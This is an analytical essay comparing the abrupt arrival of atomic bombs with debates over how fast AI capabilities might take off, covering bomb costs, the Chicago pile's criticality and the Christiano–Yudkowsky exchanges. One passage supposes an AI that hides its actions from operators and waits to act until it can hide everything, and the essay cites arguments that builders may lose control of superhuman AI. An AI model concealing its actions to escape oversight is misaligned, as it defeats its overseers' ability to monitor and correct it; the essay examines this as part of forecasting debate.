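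At $10 a pound, the conventional raids would have cost $42 million at Hiroshima and $24 million at Nagasaki. If each atomic bomb cost $25 million, the bomb was moderately cheaper than the raid at Hiroshima and cost about the same at Nagasaki. If each cost a million or two, the raids would have cost 12 to 42 times as much. If the cost of the whole programme is divided between the two bombs, they cost about thirty times as much as the raids they replaced. For a general deciding whether to order more bombs after August 1945, the appropriate figure was the marginal cost, meaning the cost of each additional bomb.

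Oppenheimer told the senators that atomic bombs were more than a hundred times cheaper for the same tonnage, and between ten and a hundred times cheaper for the same area destroyed. The physicist William Shockley reached the same range for area in a paper written late in 1945 for Vannevar Bush's group on atomic policy. According to *William Shockley on the Economics of the “Atomic Bomb Art”* (Ptak, 2008), Shockley estimated that destroying a square mile cost about $600,000 with atomic bombs and $6.5 million with conventional ones.

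We can check the conventional figure. In ten days from 9 March 1945, B-29s dropped 9,373 tons of incendiaries on four Japanese cities and destroyed 31 square miles, according to the Survey. At $10 a pound, the raids cost about $6 million a square mile. Shockley's atomic figure is harder to confirm. Hiroshima lost a little over four square miles, so his $600,000 a square mile implies a bomb costing about $2.5 million. At Sweeney's $25 million a bomb, destroying Hiroshima cost about $6 million a square mile, the same as the incendiary raids. Shockley and Oppenheimer agree so closely that they may well have relied on the same estimates, so we should hesitate to count them as independent sources.

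In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano compared costs per death. He used a thesis's figure of £5,000 per death for conventional firebombing, guessed that this was about $10,000, and assumed that each atomic bomb killed 100,000 people. On these assumptions, each bomb killed as many people as a billion dollars' worth of firebombing, so the bombs made during the war were cost-competitive with firebombing even after including the cost of the Manhattan Project.

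Two of Christiano's inputs look wrong, but the errors cancel. The Survey counted about 100,000 dead in the two cities together, half of what he assumed, though later estimates are higher. The British pound was worth about four dollars during the war, so £5,000 was $20,000 rather than $10,000. Dividing $2 billion by 100,000 deaths also gives $20,000. The Survey's totals give a similar result for conventional bombing. The Allies dropped about 160,000 tons of bombs on Japan in the other air attacks, which killed about 230,000 people. At $10 per pound of bombs, that is $14,000 per death. The marginal cost of the atomic bombs was far lower, about $500 per death even at $25 million a bomb.

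### Time per target

A reader of Christiano's post doubted that dollars and tons of TNT were the right units. Military planners do not treat them as interchangeable, and the reader compared using them to measuring an advanced AI by its operations per second. The reader proposed measuring the time needed to destroy each target instead, because conventional bombing on the scale of the atomic attacks took whole campaigns, while each atomic attack took a single mission. A commenter on Grace's post similarly argued that a government cannot buy the ability to destroy a city at the press of a button by spending another $25 million on TNT.

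The proposal is sensible, but it does not produce the jump one might expect in 1945. A fleet of bombers could also destroy a city in one attack. Conventional bombs destroyed 47% of Yokohama in less than an hour. By the Survey's figures, B-29s dropped 42,700 tons on Japan in July 1945, enough to match Hiroshima twenty times. The United States had built only nine atomic bombs by the following summer. The air force already had hundreds of heavy bombers over an almost undefended country, so the limit on atomic attacks was the supply of atomic bombs, and conventional attacks could destroy more targets per month.

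Targets per aircraft did jump, by a factor of between one and two hundred. That improvement matters when an air force has few bombers or expects to lose many of them. Brodie and his co-authors argued in 1946 that even this advantage would depend less on a bomb's price than on how many bombs a country had. With 5,000 bombs, a country that needed to land 500 on an enemy's cities could lose nine out of ten on the way and still succeed. At $1 million each, the 5,000 bombs would cost $5 billion, a small fraction of what the United States had just spent on the war.

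### The fall in cost after 1945

The price per ton soon fell below that of the first bombs. Christiano thought that by 1950, with more than a hundred weapons in the stockpile, atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper than firebombing, even with the programme's cost included. By his account, the bomb took about four years to build and another four to become substantially cheaper than conventional explosives. He said that one of his most likely errors was underestimating how quickly costs fell.

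Estimates from the time support a faster fall in cost. Early in 1946, Time's *World War III Preview* described an essay by General Henry Arnold, the wartime head of the US Army Air Forces. Arnold believed that $200 million worth of atomic bombs could have done in a single day everything the B-29s did in Japan. That is about $3 million for each of the 66 cities the B-29s attacked, so he too must have had in mind a price per bomb far below $25 million. Within a few years of the war, the chemist Harold Urey, who had worked on separating uranium, put the cost of a bomb at one to two million dollars and called the bombs cheaper for their destructiveness than any other explosive.

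By 1949, an official memorandum in the U.S. State Department's historical records treated a marked fall in the fission bomb's unit cost as established, and predicted that the hydrogen bomb's cost would fall too. In 1951 Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, told the Senate that within three years factories could be mass-producing atomic bombs for less than the price of a heavy tank, about $200,000, as Time's *Cut-Rate Defense* reported. At $200,000, a 20-kiloton bomb would cost $10 per ton of TNT equivalent, a thirtieth of the prewar price of TNT.

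These witnesses had reasons to make the bomb sound cheap. Arnold and Urey were warning the public about it, and McMahon wanted the country to rely on atomic weapons and spend less on everything else. McMahon's figure was also a forecast. But their aims differed, they had better access to the facts than Sweeney, and all of their figures are far below his.

The hydrogen bomb lowered the cost per ton again. In July 1952 RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, expected hydrogen bombs to yield between 1 and 25 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and to use about twice as much scarce material as a standard atomic bomb. They would therefore use between 25 and 625 times less material per ton of yield than a 20-kiloton bomb. Fission bombs had improved by then, and RAND used a 150-kiloton one for some of its comparisons. Hydrogen bombs would use between about 3 and 80 times less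 material per ton than that bomb. RAND was counting uranium and plutonium rather than dollars, but these materials had always been the expensive part of a bomb.

Explosive power per dollar therefore improved late and in stages. On the most likely figures, atomic bombs went from costing about as much as TNT for the same explosive power, or somewhat more, to being several times cheaper within a few years, and perhaps a hundred times cheaper or more once the hydrogen bomb arrived. This was extraordinarily fast for explosives, but the first part of the improvement came from production at the existing plants, and the cost did not drop suddenly on any one day in 1945.

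*Atomic Audit*, the history of American nuclear spending edited by Stephen Schwartz, questions whether nuclear weapons were good value. According to the description that AI Impacts quotes, American planners regarded them as a bargain from as early as 1950, but nobody ever validated this assumption, and the country went on to spend more than $5 trillion. AI Impacts treats the disagreement as weak evidence that nuclear weapons were neither radically better nor radically worse value than other weapons. It is even weaker evidence about the cost of explosive power, because Schwartz was asking whether the whole nuclear effort was worth the money, and a country can spend a great deal in total on weapons that are individually very cheap for their power.

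### Whether the measure was chosen to remove the jump

One commenter in the debate over AI and the bomb objected that anyone who wants history to look smooth can choose a technology, period and metric that make it look that way. Explosive power per dollar is one such metric, since the first bombs look ordinary by it. The commenter thought the important fact was that physics allows an explosive a million times denser in energy than any chemical one. That fact doesn't show up in a graph of prices, but it determined the strategic situation after the war.

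There is little basis for accusing AI Impacts of picking the metric to suit its conclusion, since it reported the jump in power per kilogram first and listed it among the clearest in its survey. Grace also had a reason to look at cost regardless of what she would find. Cost is an obvious place to test the idea that progress is smooth in whatever people most want, and a large jump there would have counted against that idea. She acknowledged that destruction per dollar, or the effect on the chance of winning the war, would be a better measure, but said that even the cost of energy had been hard to establish.

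The objection has more force against the particular measure. Dollars per ton of TNT was easy to calculate, but hardly anyone wanted explosive power for its own sake. Within months of the war's end, Oppenheimer and Shockley were measuring the cost per square mile destroyed, including delivery, and on that measure they thought the bomb was at least ten times better than what it replaced. Later buyers cared even less about cheap explosive power. The B61-12, one of the weapons in the modern plan, has a yield of up to 50 kilotons and replaces a bomb of up to 360. At AI Impacts' average price of $20 million a weapon, the old yield would have cost about $56 a ton and the new one costs $400. The US government chose the new bomb, despite its costing seven times as much per ton, because it did not want the extra yield.

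## The case that AI could jump as the bomb did

Yudkowsky draws two arguments from the nuclear case that don't depend on the bomb's price or its power per kilogram. The first is that slightly more of the same ingredients can make a nuclear reaction go critical, so that it keeps growing instead of dying out, and AI that improves AI might cross a similar line. The second is that nobody first built a weaker bomb that was nine-tenths atomic and did nine-tenths of the damage, so he sees no reason to expect that a nearly superintelligent AI would have nearly the effects of a superintelligent one.

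### The Chicago pile

By about 2006 Yudkowsky was using the first nuclear reactor as a model for AI, and he told its story in his 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. He and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told it again in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In 1942 Enrico Fermi's group stacked 45,000 graphite blocks, weighing 330 tonnes, in a rackets court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium. They placed 4.9 tonnes of uranium metal and 41 tonnes of uranium dioxide among the blocks. Graphite slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so a large enough pile can sustain a chain reaction even with ordinary uranium. To make the control rods, the group nailed sheets of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to wooden planks.

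On 2 December Fermi ordered a rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, and then Fermi shut the pile down. The multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006. Even at the end the pile produced only about half a watt.

A difference in k that is invisible in one generation of neutrons becomes enormous over many. After 10,000 generations, a population of neutrons has changed by a factor of

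0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005 if k is 0.999, and

1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000 if k is 1.001.

A million neutrons would fall to about 45 in the first case and grow to 22 billion in the second. A 0.2% difference in k thus changes the outcome by a factor of nearly 500 million. At k = 1.0006, the neutrons need about 1,150 generations to double, so a generation in Fermi's pile lasted about a tenth of a second, and 10,000 generations would have taken about 17 minutes.

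A tenth of a second is slow for neutrons. Most of them leave the splitting nucleus at once and reach another in about a thousandth of a second, but about 0.65% emerge seconds later, as the fragments of the nucleus decay. While k exceeds 1 by less than that 0.65%, the reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, so they limit how fast it grows. Above that margin, the other neutrons alone sustain the reaction, and it grows too fast for anyone to intervene. Physicists call this prompt criticality. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as the margin between a reactor and a nuclear explosion, which is a little loose, because a pile of ordinary uranium that went prompt critical would wreck itself long before it could explode like a bomb.

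### AI that improves AI

In the analogy, improvements to an AI take the place of neutrons, and k is the average number of further improvements that each one lets the AI find. If k is below 1, an improvement leads to a few more and then the AI is stuck until people help it. If k is above 1, improvements multiply without human help. Yudkowsky calls the resulting explosion of ability "foom".

Gains compound only if they go back into the process that produced them. *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives the example of a friend who hears about compound interest, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. After a century, the friend has collected $50,000. If he had reinvested every payment at the same rate, he would have about $1.3 million. An AI that designs a better chip for human engineers is like the friend's bond. Its returns compound only if the better chip makes the AI more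 able to design the next one.

According to a summary of Yudkowsky's December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at improving other processes should "flatline, or FOOM" when it is applied to itself, and is very unlikely to advance at anything like a human pace. The chain reaction shows why he might think so. Reactor operators use control rods to hold k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, almost exactly at 1, but nothing comparable would keep an AI to a steady pace.

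But crossing the threshold lets growth sustain itself and doesn't guarantee that it will be fast. The speed of a chain reaction depends on the length of a generation as well as on k. At k = 1.01, doubling takes about 70 generations, which is three days if each generation lasts an hour and nearly six years if each lasts a month. The world economy also reinvests its output in further growth, and it has grown by only a few per cent a year for a long time.

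### A different discontinuity from the jump in explosive power

In January 2015 Grace pointed out that Yudkowsky's criticality analogy is unrelated to the leap her group had measured. The analogy concerns what happens inside a single pile of uranium as someone adds to it, while the leap was between one kind of weapon and the next. She saw no obvious counterpart to that leap in AI.

A chain reaction and a jump in explosive power can each happen without the other. The Chicago pile went critical in December 1942, but the most powerful explosive stayed the same for another two and a half years. Grace notes that older explosives also relied on chain reactions. In gunpowder, heat from the burning grains ignites their neighbours, and a grain that gets too little heat doesn't catch. People used such reactions for a thousand years while explosives hardly improved.

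Nearly all of the bomb's seven thousand years of progress came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, so that figure doesn't measure what happens when a technology crosses a critical threshold. Grace warned against a half-remembered version of the argument, in which AI is like nuclear weapons, nuclear weapons arrived abruptly, and so AI probably will too. People who expect a gradual takeoff can make a similar mistake. Even if the first bombs cost about as much as TNT for the same power, that is no evidence against a threshold in AI self-improvement, because the cost of uranium doesn't change the point at which a pile goes critical. The argument that AI could cross such a threshold needs evidence about AI research itself, which the history of explosives doesn't provide.

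### Whether self-improvement has a threshold

Christiano replied in his 2018 essay that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He made this more precise in a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky by considering how long an AI would need to make itself superintelligent without human help. He argued that an AI that could do it in a day would come years after one that could do it in a month, so the slower one would already have made itself superintelligent. He guessed that the time needed might halve every year.

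On that guess, about 13 years separate an AI that needs two years from one that needs two hours. The slower AI would have finished 11 years before the faster one existed. Waiting for a better AI delays the start but shortens the takeoff, and if the time needed halves every h years, the takeoff that finishes first is one that lasts

h / ln(2) ≈ 1.44h.

If the time needed halves every year, that is about 17 months. For a two-hour takeoff to finish first, the time needed would have to halve every 83 minutes.

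Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year AI would come before the two-hour AI, but not that the gap would be more than two years. He thought Christiano was using "before" to mean five years when it might mean five days, and pointed to the huge difference in behaviour between a k of 0.999 and 1.001. He also didn't think every AI could get there eventually. He thought OpenAI's language model GPT-3 would never do it, even with a billion times as long to think as later systems.

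Christiano agreed about GPT-3. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who took part in the debate, then suggested where the two men differed. At some point the time an AI needs must drop from infinity to a finite number. Yudkowsky expected that number to start small, while Christiano expected it to start large and then shrink. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

The chain reaction fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's use of it suggests, because human researchers already improve AI, much as a steady outside source supplies neutrons to a pile. Even when k is below 1, the pile multiplies the source's neutrons by 1/(1 − k), or by 2 when k is 0.5 and by 10 when k is 0.9. Likewise, an AI with a k of 0.5 would double the pace of AI research even though it could not keep improving by itself. Christiano predicted such a stage, with people and AI together making progress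 twice as fast as before. So even if there is a sharp threshold, progress should speed up before AI reaches it.

Whether anyone would have time to notice depends on how fast k rises. Yudkowsky said that there was an almost critical pile only an hour before the first critical one. If k went from 0.5 to above 1 in a single training run, the stage of doubled progress might be over before it had affected anything outside the laboratory, whereas people would see the change coming if the same rise took five years. Neither man had measured k. Christiano relied on the steady improvement of hardware and software, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the pace of AI progress in a way that mattered.

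*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes generation time, a term its author takes partly from nuclear physics, central to the problem. For AI it is the time needed to go once around the loop of improvement. A loop that runs through a new method of making chips may take decades. One that runs through training a new model takes months, and one that only revises the software around an existing model can take seconds. Growth can accelerate as loops get shorter, but it can reach infinity in a finite time, even on paper, only if their length shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the first loop takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many loops fit into four years:

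2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

Real loops almost certainly have a minimum length. The paper therefore suggests that AI may accelerate from a human pace to much faster but steady exponential growth, and eventually level off.

This gives some support to each side. If the important feedback loops each take some minimum time, a takeoff within hours is less likely. But the paper also finds that these loops are extremely sensitive near the borderline between different kinds of growth, and measurements of AI ability are rough. Measurements over a limited period therefore can't confirm or rule out an explosion, and this uncertainty is close to what Yudkowsky fears. Avoiding an explosion wouldn't make AI safe either, because research running ten times faster would still fit a decade of progress into each year.

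### No "preatomic bomb"

The argument about precursors does not depend on a feedback loop. Yudkowsky argued that an early version of a technology can contain most of what goes into the later one and still do far less. He was replying to Christiano, who had written that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would transform the world almost as much. An AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability, and 95% of the ability need not produce 95% of the effect. Yudkowsky said there was no cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas, launched a year before it and handled a tenth as many transactions, "let alone a preatomic bomb". The Wright brothers had not built a powered aeroplane that flew 80% more slowly before the Flyer of 1903.

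Yudkowsky's main example comes from evolution. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design, but they have had nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano's explanation was that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas AI developers will try to make every system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky answered that evolution did not select for engineers either, yet it produced them from apes with fairly few genetic changes. He concluded that a small change in design can open up many abilities at once.

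He also thought the world outside the AI could create thresholds. A car that drives itself well in 99% of situations is almost useless if it has to handle all of them. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time, since approval takes far longer than design. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has reason to do nothing suspicious, but it may act once it can hide everything. In each case, steady improvement in the AI could have little visible effect until the last step.

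These examples show that a nearly complete technology can be nearly useless, but not that the complete version will matter at once. The first version that works is often a weak precursor of the one that changes the world. Christiano pointed out that the Wright Flyer needed a great deal of improvement before aeroplanes were important, and the Chicago pile, which produced only half a watt, is a similar case.

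The atomic bomb was unusual in that the first one that worked could destroy a city, because a weak bomb would have needed almost as much scarce uranium or plutonium as a strong one. AI developers face no such minimum, since they can train a model with a tenth of the computing power and sell it if it is useful. AI would lack useful precursors only if there were a threshold in intelligence itself, as Yudkowsky thinks there was between chimpanzees and people, or in what the world allows an AI to do. Another of his reasons for doubting that investors would find the precursors first was that inventions like the bomb often come from outside mainstream research.

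### How the argument had changed by 2025

According to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares's book mainly argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. In their online supplement, they answer the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* with "Probably". They repeat the argument about neutrons and call it a threshold effect. Adding uranium raises k smoothly from just below 1 to just above it without changing the individual collisions. A smooth upward trend in some measure of AI ability therefore doesn't reassure them.

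They are less specific than Yudkowsky was in 2008 about what the threshold would be. AI that builds better AI is still a candidate, but so are long-term memory, the ability to keep learning, and any other missing piece that might make the rest work together. They stress that a human brain is only three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's, while AI models grew about a thousandfold in the four years up to GPT-4, by an unofficial estimate. But this comparison also counts against their case, because a thousandfold increase is about five fourfold increases, and none of those produced a gap between one model and the next as large as the gap between chimpanzees and people.

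The larger change is that Yudkowsky's argument now depends much less on a threshold. In 2008, criticality was central to his case for a sudden takeoff. He and Soares now write that thresholds "don't matter all that much" to their book's case for disaster, which requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly. Yudkowsky had already said something similar in 2021, when he granted for the sake of argument that weaker AI might double the world economy first, and replied that everyone would still die. He and Soares treat the possibility of a fast takeoff mainly as a reason to act soon.

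Yudkowsky and Soares also draw a different lesson from the Chicago pile. It had almost none of the precautions an inspector would expect. High-school dropouts waiting for the draft stacked the bricks in the middle of a major city, and the physicist in charge at the university had avoided asking its president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. In their account, the city was safe because Fermi's group understood the reaction. The group knew about the delayed neutrons, could calculate what k would be, and stopped well short of prompt criticality.

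The two authors admit that Fermi could have been wrong. In the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954, the explosion was three times as powerful as its designers expected, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. They argue that AI developers understand their systems far less well than Fermi understood his pile. Grace's distinction does not weaken this use of the nuclear case, because it leaves the size of the jump in explosive power unchanged. But the argument still assumes that AI, like a reactor, has a narrow margin between being useful and being uncontrollable. Physicists could put the reactor's margin at 0.65%, but nobody has shown that AI has such a margin, or how wide it would be.

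## The case that the bomb is an exception with its own explanation

Christiano accepts that the bomb arrived abruptly, but he thinks it did so for reasons particular to nuclear weapons. He would want an equally specific reason before expecting AI to jump in the same way.

### Two premises about worse versions

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) bases its general case for a slow takeoff on two premises. The first is that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, so someone will have a slightly worse AI before anyone has an incredibly intelligent one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. If both hold, weaker AI transforms the world first. Investors would also want to fund it as soon as they could, since even six months of its profits would be enormous.

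In a post introducing the essay, he wrote that this reasoning seemed to have a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons "the biggest exception". He said he would be fairly persuaded of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would bring a sudden jump, but he had not yet found an argument for fast takeoff that convinced him.

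Only one of the premises fails for the bomb. By the two-thirds rule for blast areas, a bomb with half of Fat Man's yield would have destroyed

0.5^(2/3) ≈ 63%

of the area. Half the power would have done well over half the damage, much as the premise about effects predicts. But the critical mass would have made the weaker bomb almost as hard to build.

Part of the dispute comes from the words "slightly worse". Christiano usually means a little weaker. When Yudkowsky says that nobody built a preatomic bomb, he means a device that lacks one of the ingredients. A bomb with nine-tenths of the fissile material it needs to go critical produces no nuclear explosion at all. Developers can choose to sell a weak AI while they work on a stronger one, but they can't produce a missing insight on demand. Christiano's argument therefore works best if early systems already contain the important ingredients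 and only need more of them.

### Why nuclear weapons could jump

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano called the case for a discontinuity much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology. Potential energy comes in only a few kinds, each with its own typical density, and the gap between the chemical and nuclear kinds is huge. Success in war depends heavily on energy density. Builders can't make a nuclear bomb cheaper by making it weaker or less reliable. He concluded that the idea of continuous progress "isn't making a strong prediction about this case".

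He contrasts the bomb with nuclear power, which uses the same reaction but does not seem to have been a major discontinuity. A power station does not have to fly its fuel to a target, so it gains much less from fuel that is a million times more energy-dense. The energy gap alone was therefore not enough to cause an abrupt change.

But reactors also differ from bombs in how useful a weak one is, which complicates the comparison. The weak Chicago pile kept its uranium, and its builders learned from it how to make a stronger one, whereas a weak bomb would have used up its uranium. Nuclear power may have arrived gradually because electricity companies cared little about the weight of fuel, or because engineers could start with weak reactors and improve them. Christiano's account allows for both explanations, but we can't tell from this example which mattered more.

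*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives a similar account, in which continuous progress has two kinds of exception. Either hardly anyone is working on the technology, so a few people can leap ahead, or the technology cannot work at all until every piece is in place. Guns fit neither exception. They began as worse weapons than crossbows, and even the fifteenth-century arquebus, though easier to use and more damaging, was slower to fire and much less accurate. The author attributes the aeroplane's jump mostly to lack of effort, and treats nuclear weapons as the purer case of a jump caused by physical facts.

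But the author's illustration is wrong. In it, the Manhattan Project has uranium centrifuges but lacks the Monte Carlo algorithms (simulations based on random sampling) needed to model an implosion, and so is left with "mostly-useless metal". In fact, the project enriched its uranium by other methods, and mathematicians at Los Alamos developed the Monte Carlo method only after the war. With enough enriched uranium, the project could have built the Hiroshima bomb without any of the work on implosion. This favours Christiano's version, in which the obstacle is a minimum amount of an expensive material, over one in which many breakthroughs are needed together.

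*Takeoff speeds* considers possible reasons for a comparable jump in AI, and Christiano nearly always answers that a weaker version of the same thing would come first. One candidate is universality, the ability to learn anything given enough time. Christiano replies that if universality is so useful, developers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early, so the first universal AI will be weak. Another candidate is that powerful AI will be much quicker to put to use than present AI. He expects AI of intermediate power to take an intermediate time to put to use.

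Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first universal AI would be weak, but in his 2021 exchange with Christiano he objected that this does not tell us how long it would stay weak once somebody gave it a hundred times as much computing power. He also thought regulation and bureaucracy caused most of the delay in deployment, and that better AI would not shorten that delay until an AI could ignore them. Both objections allow for a weaker AI to come first, but for too short a time to transform anything.

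Christiano also conceded that information technology can change much more rapidly than nuclear weapons, which needed large-scale manufacturing. Even a country that knew how to make a bomb had to wait for the uranium, whereas a company can copy a finished AI model onto as many computers as it has. So a new AI could spread faster than the bomb did, even if AI has nothing like the energy gap.

### Explanation or excuse

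Yudkowsky complains that gradualists find a reason to set aside every abrupt case. He thought *Takeoff speeds* quietly put competitive manufacturing industries in the reference class for AI, the set of past cases treated as similar to it, and left out whatever had jumped. When Christiano asked for the best historical examples of technologies that depended on a key insight, Yudkowsky's suggestions included fission weapons, the Wright brothers, the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. He also pointed out that someone could write a mirror-image essay that takes fast takeoff as the default and shows that each argument for slow takeoff might fail.

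He put the charge more sharply in a discussion that Christiano, Ngo and colleagues published in December 2021. He suggested that gradualism might be like the theory that a coin always comes up heads on "Heady occasions", which are identified partly by checking how the coin landed.

In the case of the bomb, Christiano's explanation is more than an excuse, because anyone can check its conditions without knowing whether explosives ever improved suddenly. They can look up the energy in TNT and uranium, find out how much a bomber can carry, and calculate a critical mass. The conditions also distinguish the bomb from nuclear power, which came from the same discovery.

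The charge has more force against the whole collection of exceptions. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano gave a way to limit how much an exception should count, when he discussed chimpanzees and humans. Suppose a gradualist has a story that would make the exception unsurprising, and that the story had a probability p of being true before anyone looked at the exception. Then gradualism gave the exception a probability of at least about p. A rival theory can't have given it more than 1, so the exception can shift the odds towards the rival by a factor of at most

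1 / p.

If the story was as likely as not, the odds against gradualism at most double. The bomb's story consists of well-established physics, so p is close to 1 and the bomb hardly counts against gradualism. But if a theory needs four separate stories, each with an even chance of being true, the odds against it could rise by a factor of up to 2⁴ = 16. Yudkowsky replied that theories which "excuse away" contrary cases often start with a low probability. He is right that each additional story can count further against a theory, though neither man tried to calculate the total effect.

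AlphaGo shows how such an explanation might become more credible. Christiano thought progress at Go would look ordinary when measured against spending, since the field had gone from lone programmers to a large team at DeepMind. He admitted that he did not know the details and was partly guessing. But he also committed to a general rule that large improvements are easier in fields that have had little investment, and he expected enormous sums to go into AI. Because he stated the rule before the outcome was known, later events can count against it.

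Christiano also defended gradualism on the grounds that it predicts most years correctly. Batteries, solar panels and microscopes improve a little every year, and any sensible forecasting method, including Yudkowsky's, has to predict this. Christiano expected progress in a field to resemble its own past, and thought the real disagreement was whether general AI is similar to existing AI. Yudkowsky applied the principle to people, arguing that gradualists should have expected Apple to find someone 90% as good as Steve Jobs. Carl Shulman, another participant, replied that ordinary statistics predict a shortage of such people, because very few are near the top on several traits at once.

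One commenter took a position between the two men, arguing that technology usually improves gradually but doesn't have to, and that there is a visible reason why it didn't in 1945. The commenter kept the bomb in the reference class and thought its history should make people more worried about AI. This seems better than leaving the exception out. It is also compatible with Christiano's estimates, since he gave a 10–20% chance to the extreme sort of takeoff that Yudkowsky expects.

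### How often technologies jump

The bomb is one of ten large and robust discontinuities in Grace's survey. The others include the Pyramid of Djoser (structure height), the steamship Great Eastern (ship size), the first two transatlantic telegraph cables (speed of a short message), the Paris Gun of 1918 (altitude), the George Washington Bridge (bridge span), the first non-stop transatlantic flight, and the first intercontinental missile. The nine besides the bomb affected at least eight of the 37 trends, or more than a fifth, though the group had gone looking for likely jumps.

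The bomb is among the largest technological jumps, equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the missile's jump at around 500 years. The bomb ranks so high partly because explosives had been improving so slowly.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that the survey confirms that jumps usually come where physical facts imply them, as when people switch to a new method of travel or communication. That fits the telegraph, the aeroplane and the missile, but not the pyramid, the ship or the bridge, which were much larger versions of familiar things. A gradualist can answer that shipowners want cheap transport more than record size. This is reasonable, but it differs from the explanation for the bomb, so the gradualist has to allow another kind of exception.

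In a comment under the discussion by Christiano and colleagues, the forecaster Nuño Sempere listed 50 technologies, from ceramics to roller coasters, that he considered a random enough sample. He judged whether the history of each plausibly contained a discontinuity, and answered yes for 19, maybe for 13, and no or probably not for 18. He marked 12 of the possible jumps as big, which is 24% of the sample and far above the 5% that participants in the discussion had been using. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had introduced the 5% figure by supposing, for the sake of argument, that nuclear weapons were the one technology in 20 that jumped.

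Sempere's figure is rough too. He judged the size of the jumps by eye, without calculating years of progress, and he withdrew a claim about printing when a reader challenged it. His sample includes perpetual motion machines, which have never worked and so could not have shown a jump. Even if every judgement were right, a sample of 50 would leave a 95% range of about 14% to 37%.

A reply that is apparently by Shah, since its writer quotes one of Shah's remarks as his own, accepts 24% as a reasonable rate for a big jump at some point in a field's history. It then goes through the 12 cases, with the warning that its writer knew very little about most of them:

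| Verdict in the reply | Technologies |
|---|---|
| A jump that does or may bear on AI | Nuclear weapons, printing, rockets, aluminium, spaceflight |
| A first success in a field that few people were working on | Aviation, PCR (a method of copying DNA) |
| A jump in something few people were trying to improve | Petroleum use, speed of car production |
| Rapid progress from more effort or frequent inventions | Radar, radio |
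| Probably no jump | Transistors |

On this reading, at most five of the 50 technologies, or 10%, had a big jump of the kind that might be expected in AI. Shah sorted the cases after the fact, as Yudkowsky would complain, but mostly by two questions that anyone could also ask beforehand: whether people cared about the measure that jumped, and whether many of them were already trying to improve it. He did not apply these questions strictly. Scribes were producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year when printing arrived, using about 25,000 person-years of labour, and Shah counted printing even though he thought far less effort went into improving the process.

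### The chance of a jump at one moment

Sempere's 24% is the chance that a field has a big jump at any time in its history. The dispute over takeoff is about a jump at one particular stage, when AI reaches roughly human ability. Suppose that each field with a big jump has just one, and that it is equally likely to come at any point in the field's development. If the stage around human ability makes up a tenth of AI's development, the chance of a jump there is

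0.24 × 0.1 = 2.4%.

The chance would be 5% only if the stage made up about a fifth of the whole, so the two figures don't contradict each other, as noted in the reply.

The assumption that jumps are spread evenly is doubtful. Several of the big jumps in Sempere's table, including aviation, nuclear weapons and PCR, came when the technology first worked. Working AI programs have existed since the 1950s, which would make a jump at human level less likely than calculated. But if human-level AI is a new beginning, as the aeroplane was after centuries of gliders and balloons, it would come at a point where jumps are common. If half of all big jumps came at such beginnings, the chance of a big jump at human-level AI would be 12%.

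Shah gave three more reasons for a low estimate in his reply. People have put a great deal of effort into AI for 60 years, so they have probably found the easy improvements. Nothing visible in AI seems likely to cause a jump, whereas Shah thought the causes of the jumps in nuclear weapons and spaceflight were probably visible in advance, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. The jump Yudkowsky expects is also far larger than most of those in the table. Shah likened it to the first bomb able to destroy a city also being able to destroy the Earth. He said these considerations together would put the chance well below 5%, if he set aside the possibility that his whole approach was mistaken. He gave a higher chance to smaller jumps, such as world output doubling in one year before it had doubled over a four-year period.

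Shah thought the absence of a visible cause was the main point of disagreement. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had challenged this point with a thought experiment in which an alien announces in 1800 that entirely new physics will let people build bombs able to destroy cities. Bensinger argued that someone who wanted to know whether such a bomb might also ignite the atmosphere would learn almost nothing from the history of ships and buildings, and should try to work out the physics. He said that someone who knows they are in a bookshop stops worrying that most shops don't sell books, and he thought forecasts about AI should similarly depend on how intelligence works.

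Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, objected that if a jump in AI deserves a probability above 5% because it depends on facts nobody knows yet, then so do the promises of countless start-ups to revolutionise their industries. He noted that the investor Peter Thiel had backed many companies with grand plans for physical products, and that as far as he knew none had come close to carrying them out. So ignorance of the facts can't by itself justify a high estimate.

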